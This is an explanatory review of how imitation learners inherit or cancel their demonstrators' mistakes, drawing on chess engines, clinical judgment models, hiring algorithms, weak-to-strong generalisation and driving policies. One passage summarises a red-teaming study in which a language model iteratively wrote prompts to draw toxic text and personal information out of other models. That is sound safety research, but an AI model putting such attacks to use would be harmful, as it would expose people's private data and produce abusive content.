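Judging quality directly can also be unreliable. Chen and colleagues note that even people can struggle to tell which strategies are unreliable. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that automatic scores based only on a robot's movements miss the structural defects that make policies worse. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), quality scores helped on some tasks but hurt on another, because the demonstrations that looked better used a strategy that failed easily on the robot.

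An experiment by Ye and colleagues shows how much false labels can reduce accuracy. They inserted steps from later in the solution and marked them as mistakes, although some would have been fine at that point. At a rate of 0.1, this raised average accuracy from 91.8% to 95.5%, nearly as high as with real mistakes at higher rates. At a rate of 0.5, it reduced accuracy to 74.6%, although real mistakes at the same rate had given the best result.

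### Asking for more than anyone demonstrated

When the label is a number, designers may be tempted to request a higher one than any in the data. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced a network that takes a target score as input. In the Atari game Seaquest, it sometimes beat the best score in its training data when given a higher target. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that training does not constrain what the policy does when given such a target.

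High scores can also reflect luck. Suppose one action always earns 10 points, while another earns 100 points one time in twenty and otherwise nothing. The second averages only 5 points, but everyone who scored 100 took it, so a learner asked for 100 will always choose it.

A learner may also struggle to combine the best parts of different demonstrations, such as the opening of a player who later blunders and the ending of a player who opened badly. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives an example in which the data include every action in every situation, but a Decision Transformer still can't always act optimally. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that estimate the value of each situation can combine such parts, while pure imitation of high scorers may fail if nobody demonstrated the whole sequence.

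Designers can also exaggerate the difference between "good" and unlabelled behaviour instead of asking for a higher score. Amin and colleagues warn that exaggerating it too much can push a robot to extreme, aggressive movements. They preferred to be stricter about which actions counted as good.

### Getting the mistakes back out

A learner trained on labelled demonstrations can still make the mistakes, and anyone who can set the label to "bad" can request them. A prompt that contains errors may also cause them by accident, because it resembles text that preceded errors in training.

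Korbak and colleagues tested the models against deliberate attacks. Another language model wrote prompts to draw out unwanted text, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. After the last round, the tagged models still did up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, but their scores had kept getting worse, with no sign of levelling off.

The filtered models also got worse with each round, even though they had trained on far less of the unwanted material. One likely reason is that Korbak and colleagues filtered whole documents by their average score, so a bad sentence in an otherwise good document stayed in the data untagged.

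## Chess engines trained to err like people

Chess is unusually well suited to testing whether a learner can copy human mistakes. People have played more than a billion games on Lichess, a free chess website that publishes the moves, the players' ratings and the time left on their clocks. Engines are now far stronger than any human, so they can grade every move. McIlroy-Young and colleagues count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

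### Why weakening a strong engine fails

Chess sites have long made beatable opponents by limiting how far ahead a strong engine can look. Such an engine may lose about as often as a beginner without playing the moves a beginner would. McIlroy-Young and colleagues gave positions from real games to 15 weakened versions of Stockfish, the leading engine at the time. They measured move-matching accuracy, which is how often an engine picks the move the person played.

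The reported versions matched between 33% and 41% of players' moves, and all of them matched strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was the best predictor even of fairly weak players. Leela's best version reached 46%, but the accuracy of each Leela version hardly depended on the players' skill. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

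CSSLab, the Toronto research group behind Maia, says that weakened Stockfish looks like ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise mixed in. An engine limited to looking two moves ahead checks nearly everything within that distance and nothing beyond it. A beginner may plan an attack five moves deep and still leave a queen where the opponent can take it.

### Maia

McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia with the same type of network as Leela but trained it to predict the move a person made. They trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each.

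Maia doesn't search through possible continuations. When the researchers added even a small search, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because search exposes the flaws in moves that people play anyway.

Maia's accuracy ranged from 46% to just over 52%, and each network did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. CSSLab points out that this was not guaranteed, since there would be no "1100-rated style" to learn if weaker players simply mixed good moves with random blunders. Players at a given level must therefore share many of their mistakes.

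CSSLab also reports that when someone makes an "absolute howler", such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. A typical position has 20 or more legal moves, so random guessing would be right at most about 5% of the time. The text of the 2020 paper doesn't give the 25% figure, but the paper plots prediction accuracy against the quality of the human's move and reports that every Maia network is almost always more accurate than every version of Leela, including on blunders.

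The 25% figure leaves out false alarms, which are blunders that Maia predicted but the player avoided. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate network to predict only whether the next move would be a blunder. It was correct 71.7% of the time on a test set in which half the moves were blunders, far better than the move-predicting networks.

### One network for every rating

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as an input. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treated a game as text, with moves in place of words, and trained a model called Allie to continue it. Then Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3, which represents the board as 64 separate squares. They compared all these models on the same 884,049 positions from fast online games:

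| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

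Part of Maia-3's accuracy comes from taking the previous seven positions as input along with the current one. A perfect player would hardly need the earlier positions, but they help predict human moves because people follow plans that show in their recent moves.

Maia-3 takes in ratings through a method that Zhang and colleagues developed for Allie. Training adjusts two lists of 128 numbers, $e_{\text{weak}}$ for a rating of 0 and $e_{\text{strong}}$ for a rating of 5000. For a player rated $k$, the network receives a weighted average of the two:

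$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

At a rating of 1500, $\gamma$ is 0.7, so the input is 70% weak and 30% strong. The network receives one such list for the player and another for the opponent. Players rated 1500 and 1510 get almost the same input, so the network can learn about one from the other's games.

The formula accepts any rating, even one with little training data. Carlson (2026) notes in *Matilda* that all games above 2600 together made up no more of Maia-3's training data than a single 100-point band below 2600. In one middlegame position, raising both players' ratings to 3200 cut the probability of the top move from 0.65 to 0.27, a change that Carlson says the training data cannot support.

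### Why accuracy can't reach 100%

Suppose 50% of players rated 1500 choose move A in some position, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A model that has to name one move can't be right more than half the time, even if it has learned these percentages exactly. CSSLab notes that even the same person might choose differently on seeing the position again. Most positions occur only once, so it is hard to say how far 57.1% is from the highest possible score.

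Move-matching accuracy also doesn't measure how faithful a copy is. In the example, a model that always plays A matches people 50% of the time, while a perfect copy, which plays each move as often as people do, matches them only $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 38\%$ of the time.

*UniMaia* (2026) describes a second measure, expected accuracy, which is the probability the model gave the human's move. A model can maximise this too by putting all its probability on A. But cross-entropy, the loss used in training, is lowest for the perfect copy.

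### Whether the copies blunder often enough

Otter, a model released in August 2026, takes in the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock. Kumar S (2026) reports in *Otter* that the model still systematically underpredicts blunders, a limitation "shared by all prior human chess models". Kumar S explains that blunders carry little weight in the loss because they are rare, and that a model that predicts the most common move will always underrepresent rare ones.

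The second reason is sound. A model that always plays the most likely move, like one sampled at a temperature near zero, blunders only where a blunder is the most popular choice. This also helps explain why such engines can play better than the people they copy.

The first reason, rarity, explains less. Suppose 5% of players blunder in some position and the rest find a safe move. The average loss is lowest, at 0.199, when the model assigns the blunder a probability of 5%. Assigning it 3% raises the loss by only 0.006, so training does little to correct the error. Assigning it 7% raises the loss by even less, 0.003. Rarity should therefore make a model's estimates of blunders imprecise, but it doesn't explain why they would be consistently too low.

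Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, avoided the problem of the likeliest move by sampling at temperature 1. They trained two nearly identical models, only one of which received the clock, and tested them on positions from real games in which the player had less than 5% of the starting time left:

| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
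| People | 11.6% |
| Model with the clock | 11.4% |
| Model without the clock | 9.5% |
| Model with the clock, given a false reading that showed plenty of time | 9.0% |

The model without the clock was too strong in some situations, but it played worse than people who had plenty of time, because it had learned one average policy for calm and hurried play. As in the siren problem, the players could see something that the learner couldn't. Kumar S's claim is therefore right about models that choose the most likely move, but a model that samples its moves and sees the clock can blunder about as often as people do.

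A matching blunder rate doesn't show that the model makes the same blunders as people. It may have learned some from human games and introduced others itself. In severe time trouble, giving the model clock information raised its move-matching accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1%, but that figure covers good moves as well as bad ones.

The standard tests show little about how well an engine imitates human mistakes, because they leave out moves made under severe time pressure, when people blunder most. Maia-3's training data also left out these moves. When Dziwniel and Lu tested a larger model against Maia-3 on the same new games, it led by only 0.4 percentage points on positions chosen by Maia-3's rules, but by 4.9 points in severe time trouble.

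### Mistakes that strong players don't make

Chess engines trained to imitate experts can play worse than the experts do. Zhang and colleagues had several versions of Allie, along with Maia, play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version sampled its moves without search, with its rating input set to match the opponent's. Against players rated 2500, it performed like a player rated 2136.

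Zhang and colleagues observe that models without search give away pieces in ways that strong players do not, so the models are adding mistakes of their own. An expert would look ahead and reject a move that seems natural but fails a few moves later. A network that only predicts the next move may still give such moves some probability, and will sometimes play one over a whole game.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a small amount of search to Allie. The model predicts how long a person would think about each position, and it explores more continuations where people would think longer. It explores about 50 on average. With this search, its performance rating against players rated 2500 rose to 2528. Across all levels, the average gap between its strength and its opponents' fell from 127 Elo points to 49. A version that explored 50 continuations for every move reached only 2318 against the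 strongest group.

Search raised Allie's move-matching accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points but added almost 400 Elo points against the strongest group. A single blunder can lose a game but barely affects an average over hundreds of thousands of moves. A model can therefore score well on move-matching and still be much weaker than the people it imitates.

Carlson's hybrid, Matilda, keeps the human model and the search separate. It takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely, has Stockfish evaluate them, and uses a small trained network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. The adjustment lowered prediction loss by only about 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2800, but by 21.9% for those above 3000, where accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.2%. Below 2500, where Matilda had no Stockfish evaluations, it did about as well as Maia-3.

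Search helped Matilda predict the skilled moves of players rated 2800 or higher, but made it slightly worse at predicting their other moves, including their mistakes. Its prediction loss was 34.5% lower than Maia-3's when these players chose Stockfish's top move, but 3.8% higher when they chose another.

Carlson also had to make sure the demonstrators were human. Between 76% and 98% of the raw data for ratings above 3000 came from declared bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. A learner trained on this unfiltered data would mostly have copied other machines.

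### What the model still represents when it blunders

A model set to a low rating might blunder because it fails to encode something important on the board, or because it encodes the same information as at higher ratings but uses it differently. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined Maia-2's internals to find out which. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones.

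They first trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and the rating setting made almost no difference to their accuracy.

The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move. In the lowest rating band, the model found the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. When they trained the new layer only on the network's activity at the highest rating setting, the model still reached 80.0% in the lowest band.

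A player who gives away a queen has usually not noticed the threat. Maia-2 seems to detect the threat and play the losing move anyway, so it copies weak players' mistakes but not their cause. This hardly matters for an opponent in a practice game, but Jiao and colleagues point out that it does matter for a tutoring program that uses such a model to infer what a pupil knows.

Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each concept, on positions where the full model could already find the best move at its highest setting. Outside the lowest rating band, these layers did worse than the original, on average, in positions that involved other concepts. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model has hidden master-level skill.

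### Opponents and coaches

The obvious use for human-like mistakes is in a practice opponent. According to the project's website, Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess*, its engine can now target any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600. An opponent that errs like other players at their own level gives people better practice at exploiting the mistakes they will meet in real games than a weakened Stockfish does.

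The same predictions could help a coach. CSSLab suggests using Maia to sort a player's blunders into predictable and random ones. Other players also make the predictable ones, so they are worth studying. The random ones are closer to slips, and studying the position may not prevent more of them. Ashton Anderson, who leads the project, told the University of Toronto that Maia can pick out "repeated mistakes you make that are typical of your level".

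A personalised model could also learn the habits that set a player apart from others with the same rating. The project says it can mirror a person's style from 20 games. Carlson's results suggest the benefit may be small. Giving Matilda a short numerical description of the individual player lowered its loss by about 1.4% for players rated 1000 to 1250, and by 0.3% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Retraining a whole network on one person helps more. According to Carlson, earlier work that did this raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but needed at least 5,000 games from each player.

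Some evidence suggests that people enjoy these opponents. In a survey after their games, many players were positive about Allie, and one liked that it "makes human mistakes" instead of the absurd ones a weakened Stockfish makes. Others complained that it blundered late in the game and sometimes took a long time to play the only sensible move. All the players knew they were playing a bot, which may have affected what they noticed.

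There is much less evidence that human-like opponents make people better at chess. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Much Can AI Improve Human Performance* describes a study that took advantage of uneven access to chess computers, which became widely available in Western countries from 1977 but remained practically unavailable in the Soviet Union. The researchers concluded that practice against computers significantly improved players' performance. Those computers weren't trained on human games, so the study supports practising against a machine but provides no evidence about the kind of mistakes it should make.

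Poulidis's *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week experiment in which more than 200 chess-club students played an engine that adapted to them. The experiment tested whether letting students ask for the solution reduces the effort that builds skill. Neither study shows whether copying human mistakes helps players learn, because neither compared a human-like opponent with a weakened engine of the same strength.

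## Which mistakes cancel out and which survive imitation

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each of the nine original Maia engines plays better than the people it learned from. They compare playing Maia 1100, which learned from players rated around 1100, to playing a committee of such players. The committee's members "average out their idiosyncratic mistakes", but the engine still makes plenty of human-like blunders, so averaging must remove only some mistakes.

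Chess moves can't be averaged, so it is inaccurate to say that the engine Maia aims for the average move. An engine that always plays the likeliest move picks the one its demonstrators would play most often in that position, so it copies a mistake only when that mistake is more common than any other move.

### Models of judges that beat the judges

Psychologists found a similar effect long before researchers cloned chess players. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had used questionnaire results from 861 psychiatric patients to judge how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores to that psychologist's ratings. The fitting did not use the patients' true diagnoses, so this was behavioural cloning with a very simple learner.

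The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the true diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. Of the models, 86% did better than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg fitted the models to only 123 patients and tested them on the rest, 79% still did better.

People get bored and tired, and may rate the same patient differently on different days. A weighted sum always gives the same rating. But it also loses any skill that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores mean something only in combination. Goldberg used a formula that separates these two effects:

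$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$$

Here $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings, and $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. $G$ is the correlation between those two sums. $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, and it measures the judge's skill beyond any weighted sum.

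For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68 and $R_e$ was 0.46, and multiplying them gives the model's accuracy of 0.31. Multiplying again by the psychologist's $R_s$ of 0.77 lowers this to 0.24, and the psychologist's extra skill adds back a little under 0.05. So the model gained about 0.07 in accuracy by being consistent, but lost about 0.05 because it was too simple to capture the extra skill.

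Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave a correlation of 0.35, which was better than modelling a typical psychologist. A model of that average reached 0.33. The average was already consistent, so modelling it removed little noise and lost some skill. The average was also more accurate than a typical psychologist, but the most accurate one reached 0.39.

Models with random weights can predict as well as models of experts, which casts doubt on the idea that models of experts succeed by extracting the experts' real knowledge from their erratic behaviour. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of this idea that Dawes and Corrigan published in 1974. They compared models of judges with models whose weights were random except for the direction in which each piece of information should count. In one study, people predicted the grades of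 graduate students at Illinois. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, compared with 0.50 for models of those people, 0.51 for the random models and 0.60 for models with equal weights.

Much of the benefit therefore came from applying any sensible rule consistently. The experts contributed by knowing which information to look at and whether it counted for or against a conclusion.

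A model that copies experts consistently does not correct the mistakes they share. Goldberg quotes a warning from 1965 that judges with common misconceptions would pass them on to their model. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes a study published in 1917 in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop. The experts agreed substantially with one another, and a model of the typical expert matched their ratings closely, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear, and because they shared this error, asking more of them would hardly have helped.

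Armstrong points out that consistency can make matters worse. Reviewers for academic journals tend to be biased against surprising results, so a researcher who has one is better off with an erratic reviewer, who will occasionally accept the paper, than with a consistent copy of that reviewer, which would always reject it.

### Lapses that a learner can use

Those occasional lapses are valuable to a learner that can see how things turned out. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, considers a recruiter choosing between two candidates, who have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_0$ of passing an interview. The first is the better candidate, but the recruiter is biased towards the second. If $r$ is the recruiter's bonus for a successful choice, $b$ is the strength of the bias and $\eta$ is a random shift in mood, the recruiter picks the better candidate when

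$$r p_1 + \eta > r p_0 + b$$

Suppose $r = 1$, $p_1 = 0.6$, $p_0 = 0.4$ and $b = 0.5$. The recruiter then picks the better candidate only when $\eta$ exceeds 0.3. If the recruiter's mood never pushes $\eta$ that high, no such candidate gets an interview, and the records contain no evidence that they would have done well. If it sometimes does, a few are interviewed, and an algorithm trained on interview results can learn that the recruiter undervalued them. Cowgill concludes that such algorithms remove human bias only when the human decisions are noisy enough, and otherwise preserve it or make it worse.

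Cowgill tested this at a large company that was hiring software engineers. Candidates whom the algorithm chose but recruiters would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than candidates whom both chose. The largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters seldom picked but had judged inconsistently. Cowgill also cites evidence from Kleinberg and colleagues that machine judgement can be less biased than human judgement, even when it is based on historical data.

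Neither algorithm is a pure imitation learner, because each had outcomes to learn from. A model trained just to imitate the recruiters would have learned only that they seldom chose these candidates. It would never have chosen them at a temperature near zero, which would have eliminated the lapses that made Cowgill's algorithm work.

### Voting among chess players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues formalise the committee effect in a set of theorems. They define transcendence as scoring higher than the best demonstrator, which is a harder test than Goldberg's comparison with the typical judge. Their first proposition is the limit described in the first section. At temperature 1, their idealised learner only matches its demonstrators' average, so it can't transcend them.

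The second proposition is that a learner at a low enough temperature beats every demonstrator if and only if a learner that always takes the most likely action does too.

Even a single demonstrator's mistakes can cancel out if they are random. If someone plays the best move 70% of the time and otherwise picks a legal move at random, the best move is still the most likely one in every position.

The condition also holds for a group of specialists who each play perfectly in some positions and guess in the rest. Suppose five specialists are each expert in a different fifth of the positions, and every position has 20 legal moves, one of them right. In any position, one specialist plays the right move and the other four guess, so the right move gets $\frac{1}{5} + \frac{4}{5}\times\frac{1}{20} = 24\%$ of the probability and each wrong move gets 4%. Each specialist plays the right move 24% of the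 time overall, and so does a learner at temperature 1. Near temperature zero, the learner always plays the right move.

The demonstrators also need to make different mistakes. In a position with two traps, one player might find the right move 45% of the time and otherwise fall into the first trap, while another finds it equally often but otherwise falls into the second. A low-temperature copy of either player alone would always fall into a trap. A low-temperature copy of both would choose the right move, because its combined probability is 45% and each trap's is only 27.5%.

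Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Lichess games written out as text. These models, called ChessFormers, had 50 million parameters and received no board or list of the rules. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths.

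At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500, far above anyone they had learned from. The third did not exceed its limit of 1500.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games played by the weakest model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The concentrated gains fit how weak players often lose, which is by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If each player blunders at a different moment, the vote avoids nearly all the blunders.

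Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training games were not varied enough. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a noisy player rated 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. But those positions come mainly from openings and endgames, because almost every position in the middle of a game is unique. The moves may also vary less simply because more players find the good one.

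The Maia engines give a reason to doubt this explanation. Anderson and colleagues say that all nine play above their training range, including the one trained on players rated 1900. They don't say how far above, but if they are right, players well above 1500 must still make mistakes that cancel out. A network of modest size that isn't shown the board may have trouble getting past 1500, whichever players it imitates. That would also explain why the other two models stopped at about the same level. Training a larger network on the same games would help show which explanation is right.

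A vote can only choose among moves that the demonstrators made reasonably often. Zhang and colleagues stress that their result is about removing errors, and they give no evidence that a low temperature produces ideas beyond those of a human expert. A vote also doesn't guarantee a good copy, since a learner can add mistakes of its own, as Allie did when it played without search.

### How the same setting removes slips and hardens shared mistakes

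Lowering the temperature helps when the demonstrators' wrong answers differ from one another and hurts when they are the same. The table shows how often a perfect copy of the demonstrators would be wrong on three kinds of question.

| How people answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, the rest spread evenly over eight wrong answers | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| 20% right, the rest spread evenly over sixteen wrong answers | 80% | 50% | 0% |
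| 30% right, the rest all giving the same wrong answer | 70% | 84% | 100% |

More people answer the third question correctly than the second, but the vote produces the right answer to the second and a wrong answer to the third. The result depends less on how many people are right than on whether any single wrong answer is more popular.

An overall score can hide this. Suppose a test has 80 questions of the first kind and 20 of the third. At temperature 1, the copy on average gets 54 right, with 32 slips on the first kind and 14 shared mistakes on the third. At a temperature near zero, it gets 80 right, but it now makes the shared mistake on all 20 questions of the third kind.

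The remaining mistakes are also harder to notice. At temperature 1, someone who asks a question of the third kind several times will get different answers, which is a warning that something may be wrong. Near temperature 0, the copy gives the same wrong answer every time, even though the network still assigns 30% probability to the right one.

### When experts can outvote a common mistake

All this assumes that every demonstrator contributes equally to every question, but in real text people tend to write about what they know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, use this tendency to extend the earlier theory. They distinguish three ways a learner can outperform its sources, which they call denoising, selection and generalisation.

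Denoising is the vote described above. To test it, Abreu and colleagues invented many facts about fictional people and places, so that no language model could have learned them already. They gave each simulated expert true information about a fixed share of the facts and false information about the rest. They then generated short paragraphs from each expert's information and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on them. With 100 experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but its accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to that of a single expert.

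The arithmetic is the same as in the second row of the table. About 20 experts out of 100 answer any given question correctly, and the other 80 choose wrong answers independently, so the right answer is usually the most common. Real people's errors are rarely this independent.

Selection can work even when they don't. It requires people to write more often about subjects they understand than about subjects they get wrong. For two experts, $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a learner sampling at temperature 1 can beat both only if

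$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

Here $r_a$ is how well expert $a$ does on a question, $g_a$ is the probability that a text on that question comes from $a$, and the average is over all test questions. In other words, the experts who do better on a question should tend to write more of the texts about it.

Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 60%. If the doctor writes 90% of the medical texts and the lawyer 90% of the legal ones, a learner that samples from what it learned scores $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 84\%$. It beats both without changing the sampling temperature. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' first proposition, which assumes that each demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question.

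The same weighting can overturn a popular mistake. Suppose 90 people believe a medical myth and 10 specialists know it is false. If everyone writes about it once, 90% of the texts repeat the myth, and a learner at a low temperature always will too. If each specialist instead writes about it 20 times, 200 texts are correct and 90 are false, so a low-temperature learner gets it right. For this to work, the specialists have to write more than nine times as often as the believers, and a single specialist would have to write more than 90 times as often.

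In the experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts, the model was almost always right, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. The more strictly the experts kept to their own areas, the better the model did.

This is good evidence that a model can combine narrow specialists, but weaker evidence that it can overcome a shared mistake. Abreu and colleagues describe corrupting each expert's facts separately, so the false answers may well have differed from one expert to another. A model will also fail to correct a myth if experts find it too silly to write about, or if the people who believe it write the most. Researchers should therefore measure how common shared misconceptions are in published text instead of assuming an answer.

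Generalisation differs because no expert knows the answer. One expert might know which country a person was born in and another might know that country's currency, and the model has to combine the two facts. A one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. The result shows that a learner can go beyond what its demonstrators knew. But the experts in this test never stated anything false, so it doesn't show what happens when one of the combined facts is a mistake the experts share.

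### Learners that are abler than their teachers

The learners discussed so far had to get everything from their demonstrators, but a large language model already knows a great deal before anyone trains it on a particular task. This might help it reject its demonstrators' mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes how Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 by fine-tuning a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The student outperformed its supervisor, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model at the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them.

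The fraction measures how much the student recovers of the gap between its weak supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if it learned from correct answers. If those accuracies are 60% and 90%, a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap. A student that scored 75% would recover half of it.

Burns and colleagues also found that larger students repeated their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, even though larger students can fit more complicated patterns. All of the students still copied some errors.

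To reduce the copying further, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the loss. In simplified form, it is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_{\text{weak}}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE is cross-entropy, $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_{\text{weak}}$ is the supervisor's answer and $\hat f$ is the answer the student currently favours. At $\alpha = 0$, the student is trained only to imitate the supervisor. Suppose the student favours one answer and the supervisor firmly gives another. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the loss is lowest when the student gives its own answer a probability of 75%, so it still favours that answer. The extra term made students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

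The confidence term helps only if the student's own answer is better than the supervisor's. If the student learned a common misconception from its original training text, the term helps preserve that misconception even when the supervisor is right. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore emphasises finding out whether the student knows the correct answer.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that training a strong student directly on weaker models holds it to a less capable policy and erodes general abilities it already has. The proposed method treats the difference between a stronger and a weaker model as the direction of improvement and applies it to the student's own starting point, so the student can learn from the improvement without having to copy either model's overall level.

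### Why some errors fail to transfer

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* lists three reasons that earlier papers give for why a student copies only part of its teacher's error: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or training stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes related theory in which the student outperforms its teacher because it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes.

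If this is right, a good student should disagree with its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic inequality:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

Misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that vanishes in the ideal case. If the teacher's error is 5, the misfit is 2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the student's error is at most $5 - 2 + 0.5 = 3.5$. Disagreement alone doesn't show that the student is better than its teacher, because a student that has learned badly also disagrees. In that case $\epsilon$ is large, and the inequality guarantees little or no improvement.

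Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly what transfers in a simpler setting, where the student fits a linear rule to a fixed set of features. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, $e_{\parallel}$, and a part that it can't, $e_{\perp}$. For the most basic student of this kind,

$$\text{Error}_{\text{supervisor}} = \|e_{\parallel}\|^2 + \|e_{\perp}\|^2, \qquad \text{Error}_{\text{student}} = A + \|e_{\parallel}\|^2$$

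where $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. Imagine a teacher who marks long essays too generously and also marks untidy handwriting too harshly. A student model that reads typed copies can learn the first bias but not the second.

Suppose the two parts of the supervisor's error have sizes 4 and 1, for a total of 5, and $A$ is 2. If the student can't represent the larger part, its error is $2 + 1 = 3$. If it can't represent the smaller part, its error is $2 + 4 = 6$, which is worse than the supervisor's. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases, so the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to choose. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that strong students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own.

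Voting removes errors that differ between demonstrators, even if they are easy to learn, while a limited student removes errors it can't represent, even if every supervisor makes them. The errors most likely to survive both are simple and widely shared, such as the corn judges' preference for long ears. However, the formula covers only linear students. Full fine-tuning lets a language model change its features, so the errors it can represent may change during training.

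Li and Cai show that comparing supervisors' answers with one another can't, in general, identify the bad supervisors. If every supervisor is off by the same amount, their answers look just as they would if the truth had shifted by that amount and the supervisors didn't share that error. In one of their examples, each of two supervisors gives the same answers in two possible worlds that differ only in the truth, so no one can tell from the answers which world is real. Training on the first supervisor raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other.

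A few answers checked against the truth can help a great deal. Li and Cai prove that choosing the best weights for $m$ supervisors requires learning at most $m - 1$ unknown quantities about the truth, however many features the student uses. But the weights must add up to one, so an error that all the supervisors share remains at full strength whatever the weights are. If the student can represent that error, removing it requires training on some correct answers as well.

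## Driving policies cloned from human drivers

A cloned driving policy can inherit its demonstrators' mistakes, such as rolling through a stop sign, and add its own, such as drifting out of a lane they stayed in. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of this drifting back to 1988, when imitation learning began.

### How small copying errors grow

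Suppose a policy lets the car drift slightly towards the kerb. Its demonstrators kept to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. The policy is now more likely to make another error, which would take the car even further from the situations in its training data.

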